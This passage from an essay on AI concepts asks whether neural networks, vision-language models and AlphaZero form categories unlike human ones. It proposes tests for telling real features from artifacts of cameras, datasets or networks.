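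The objection also applies to text, because people wrote nearly all the language that Xu and colleagues' models learned from. When a model groups whales with mammals, it may be because biologists have explained many times that whales are mammals.

Models can differ from people in how specifically they name things. People usually say "pliers" rather than "tool" or "needle-nose pliers", and psychologists call this middle level the basic level. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet labels had to choose a breed for every dog. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that two newer models, which handle both pictures and text, use basic-level names much as people do. When prompted to answer as experts, the models changed their usage in the same direction as human experts. This is expected of models that learn from people's descriptions, so it isn't evidence that the world itself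 favours the basic level.

Even when a model gives the same answers as people, it may not reach them the same way. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) makes this point about general statements such as "birds fly", which people accept even though they know penguins can't fly. A model may accept the statement for the same reasons, or only because the sentence is common.

Adversarial features are harder to explain in this way because nobody labelled them, but the labels on the training pictures still determine what those features predict. A texture helps a network recognise sweaters because people sorted the pictures into sweaters and other things. The network may therefore recognise a human category in an alien way, with a boundary that differs from ours only in unusual cases, such as deliberately altered pictures.

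A system that learned without human examples is a better place to look for concept boundaries unlike human ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In work published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activations for concepts that might be new to people. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

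They then tested whether four chess grandmasters could learn the concepts. The players first tried positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in similar positions, and finally tried new positions. All four improved. The sample was small, and practice may have helped, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts. The players learned from examples, without a definition, which is also how Cappelen and Dever suggest people might acquire an alien category.

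Chess is a special case because people invented its rules, but those rules, rather than custom, determine whether a position is winning. If a concept helps both AlphaZero and grandmasters find better moves, it tracks something about chess that doesn't depend on who is playing. It would be objective in the sense used here even if no human had ever thought of it.

### Real features and artifacts

These differences show that what a learner picks up depends on its design and data. A sceptic could treat them as further evidence that concept boundaries are accidents of the learner, but a pattern that only one kind of learner detects can still be real, like the ultraviolet light that bees see and people don't. A pattern that predicts well on new data could therefore be objective even if it is alien to people.

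Buckner accepts that adversarial features predict real data and aren't merely accidents of one training set, but he asks whether they are features of the things pictured or artifacts of the networks' own processing. Lens flare is an artifact of this kind. When the sun shines into a camera lens, bright circles appear in the photograph. They reliably indicate where the sun was, but there were no circles in the sky. If some adversarial features are like this, good predictions don't show that the network has found a category of things in the world.

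Suppose a network uses a fine pattern to recognise sweaters. Further tests could help to show where the pattern comes from.

| If the pattern is | New sweaters, same cameras and network | The same sweaters, different cameras and network | A microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quirk of the dataset, such as one shop's backdrop | it stops predicting | it may still predict if the backdrop is the same | shows nothing relevant in the wool |
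| an artifact of the camera or network | it still predicts | it stops predicting | shows nothing that matches it |
| a feature of the sweaters | it still predicts | it still predicts, if the new equipment can detect it | shows a matching pattern in the knitting |

The middle column is the most useful for separating an artifact from a real feature, but neither result is conclusive. If the pattern disappears with a new camera, the new camera may be too coarse to record it. If it survives in a new network, the two networks may produce the same artifact. Adversarial examples often work on networks with different designs, which is evidence that they don't depend on one network. But many of those networks process images in similar ways, and their training images came from similar cameras and went through similar file compression.

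A stronger test would change one stage at a time. Researchers could photograph the same sweaters with different sensors, save the pictures without compression and train networks of very different designs on them. They could also alter a sweater's knitting while keeping its shape and colour the same. If the network's response changed only with the knitting, that would be good evidence that it had detected a real texture. If the response changed with the file format, the network would be detecting a pattern introduced when the pictures were saved.

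Researchers may still be able to use an artifact once they understand it. A photographer who knows how lenses work can infer the sun's position from lens flare, but it would be a mistake to classify landscapes by whether circles of flare appear in the sky.

These tests apply to human concepts too. People put the pure yellow light and the mixture of red and green in the same colour category because human vision can't distinguish them, though a spectrometer easily can. People aren't wrong to call both lights yellow, because "yellow" describes how things look to people. But anyone who inferred that both lights have the same wavelengths would be wrong.

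The network may still draw the boundary of "sweater" incorrectly, even if the sweater pattern is a real feature of the knitting. A knitted cushion cover may have the same texture. Freiesleben complains that networks often give such clues too much weight, so that texture can override the shape of the whole object. In his loan example, people with more pets may be more likely to repay, but buying a bird doesn't make anyone more creditworthy, so a model that raised an applicant's score for buying one would be treating a clue as a cause.

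The network is wrong about the cushion cover because ordinary usage settles that case. But what shortens people's lives or wins games of chess doesn't depend on usage. If a system's category predicts those things better than the human one, and continues to do so when researchers change the instruments and intervene on the suspected cause, people would have reason to adopt its boundary.
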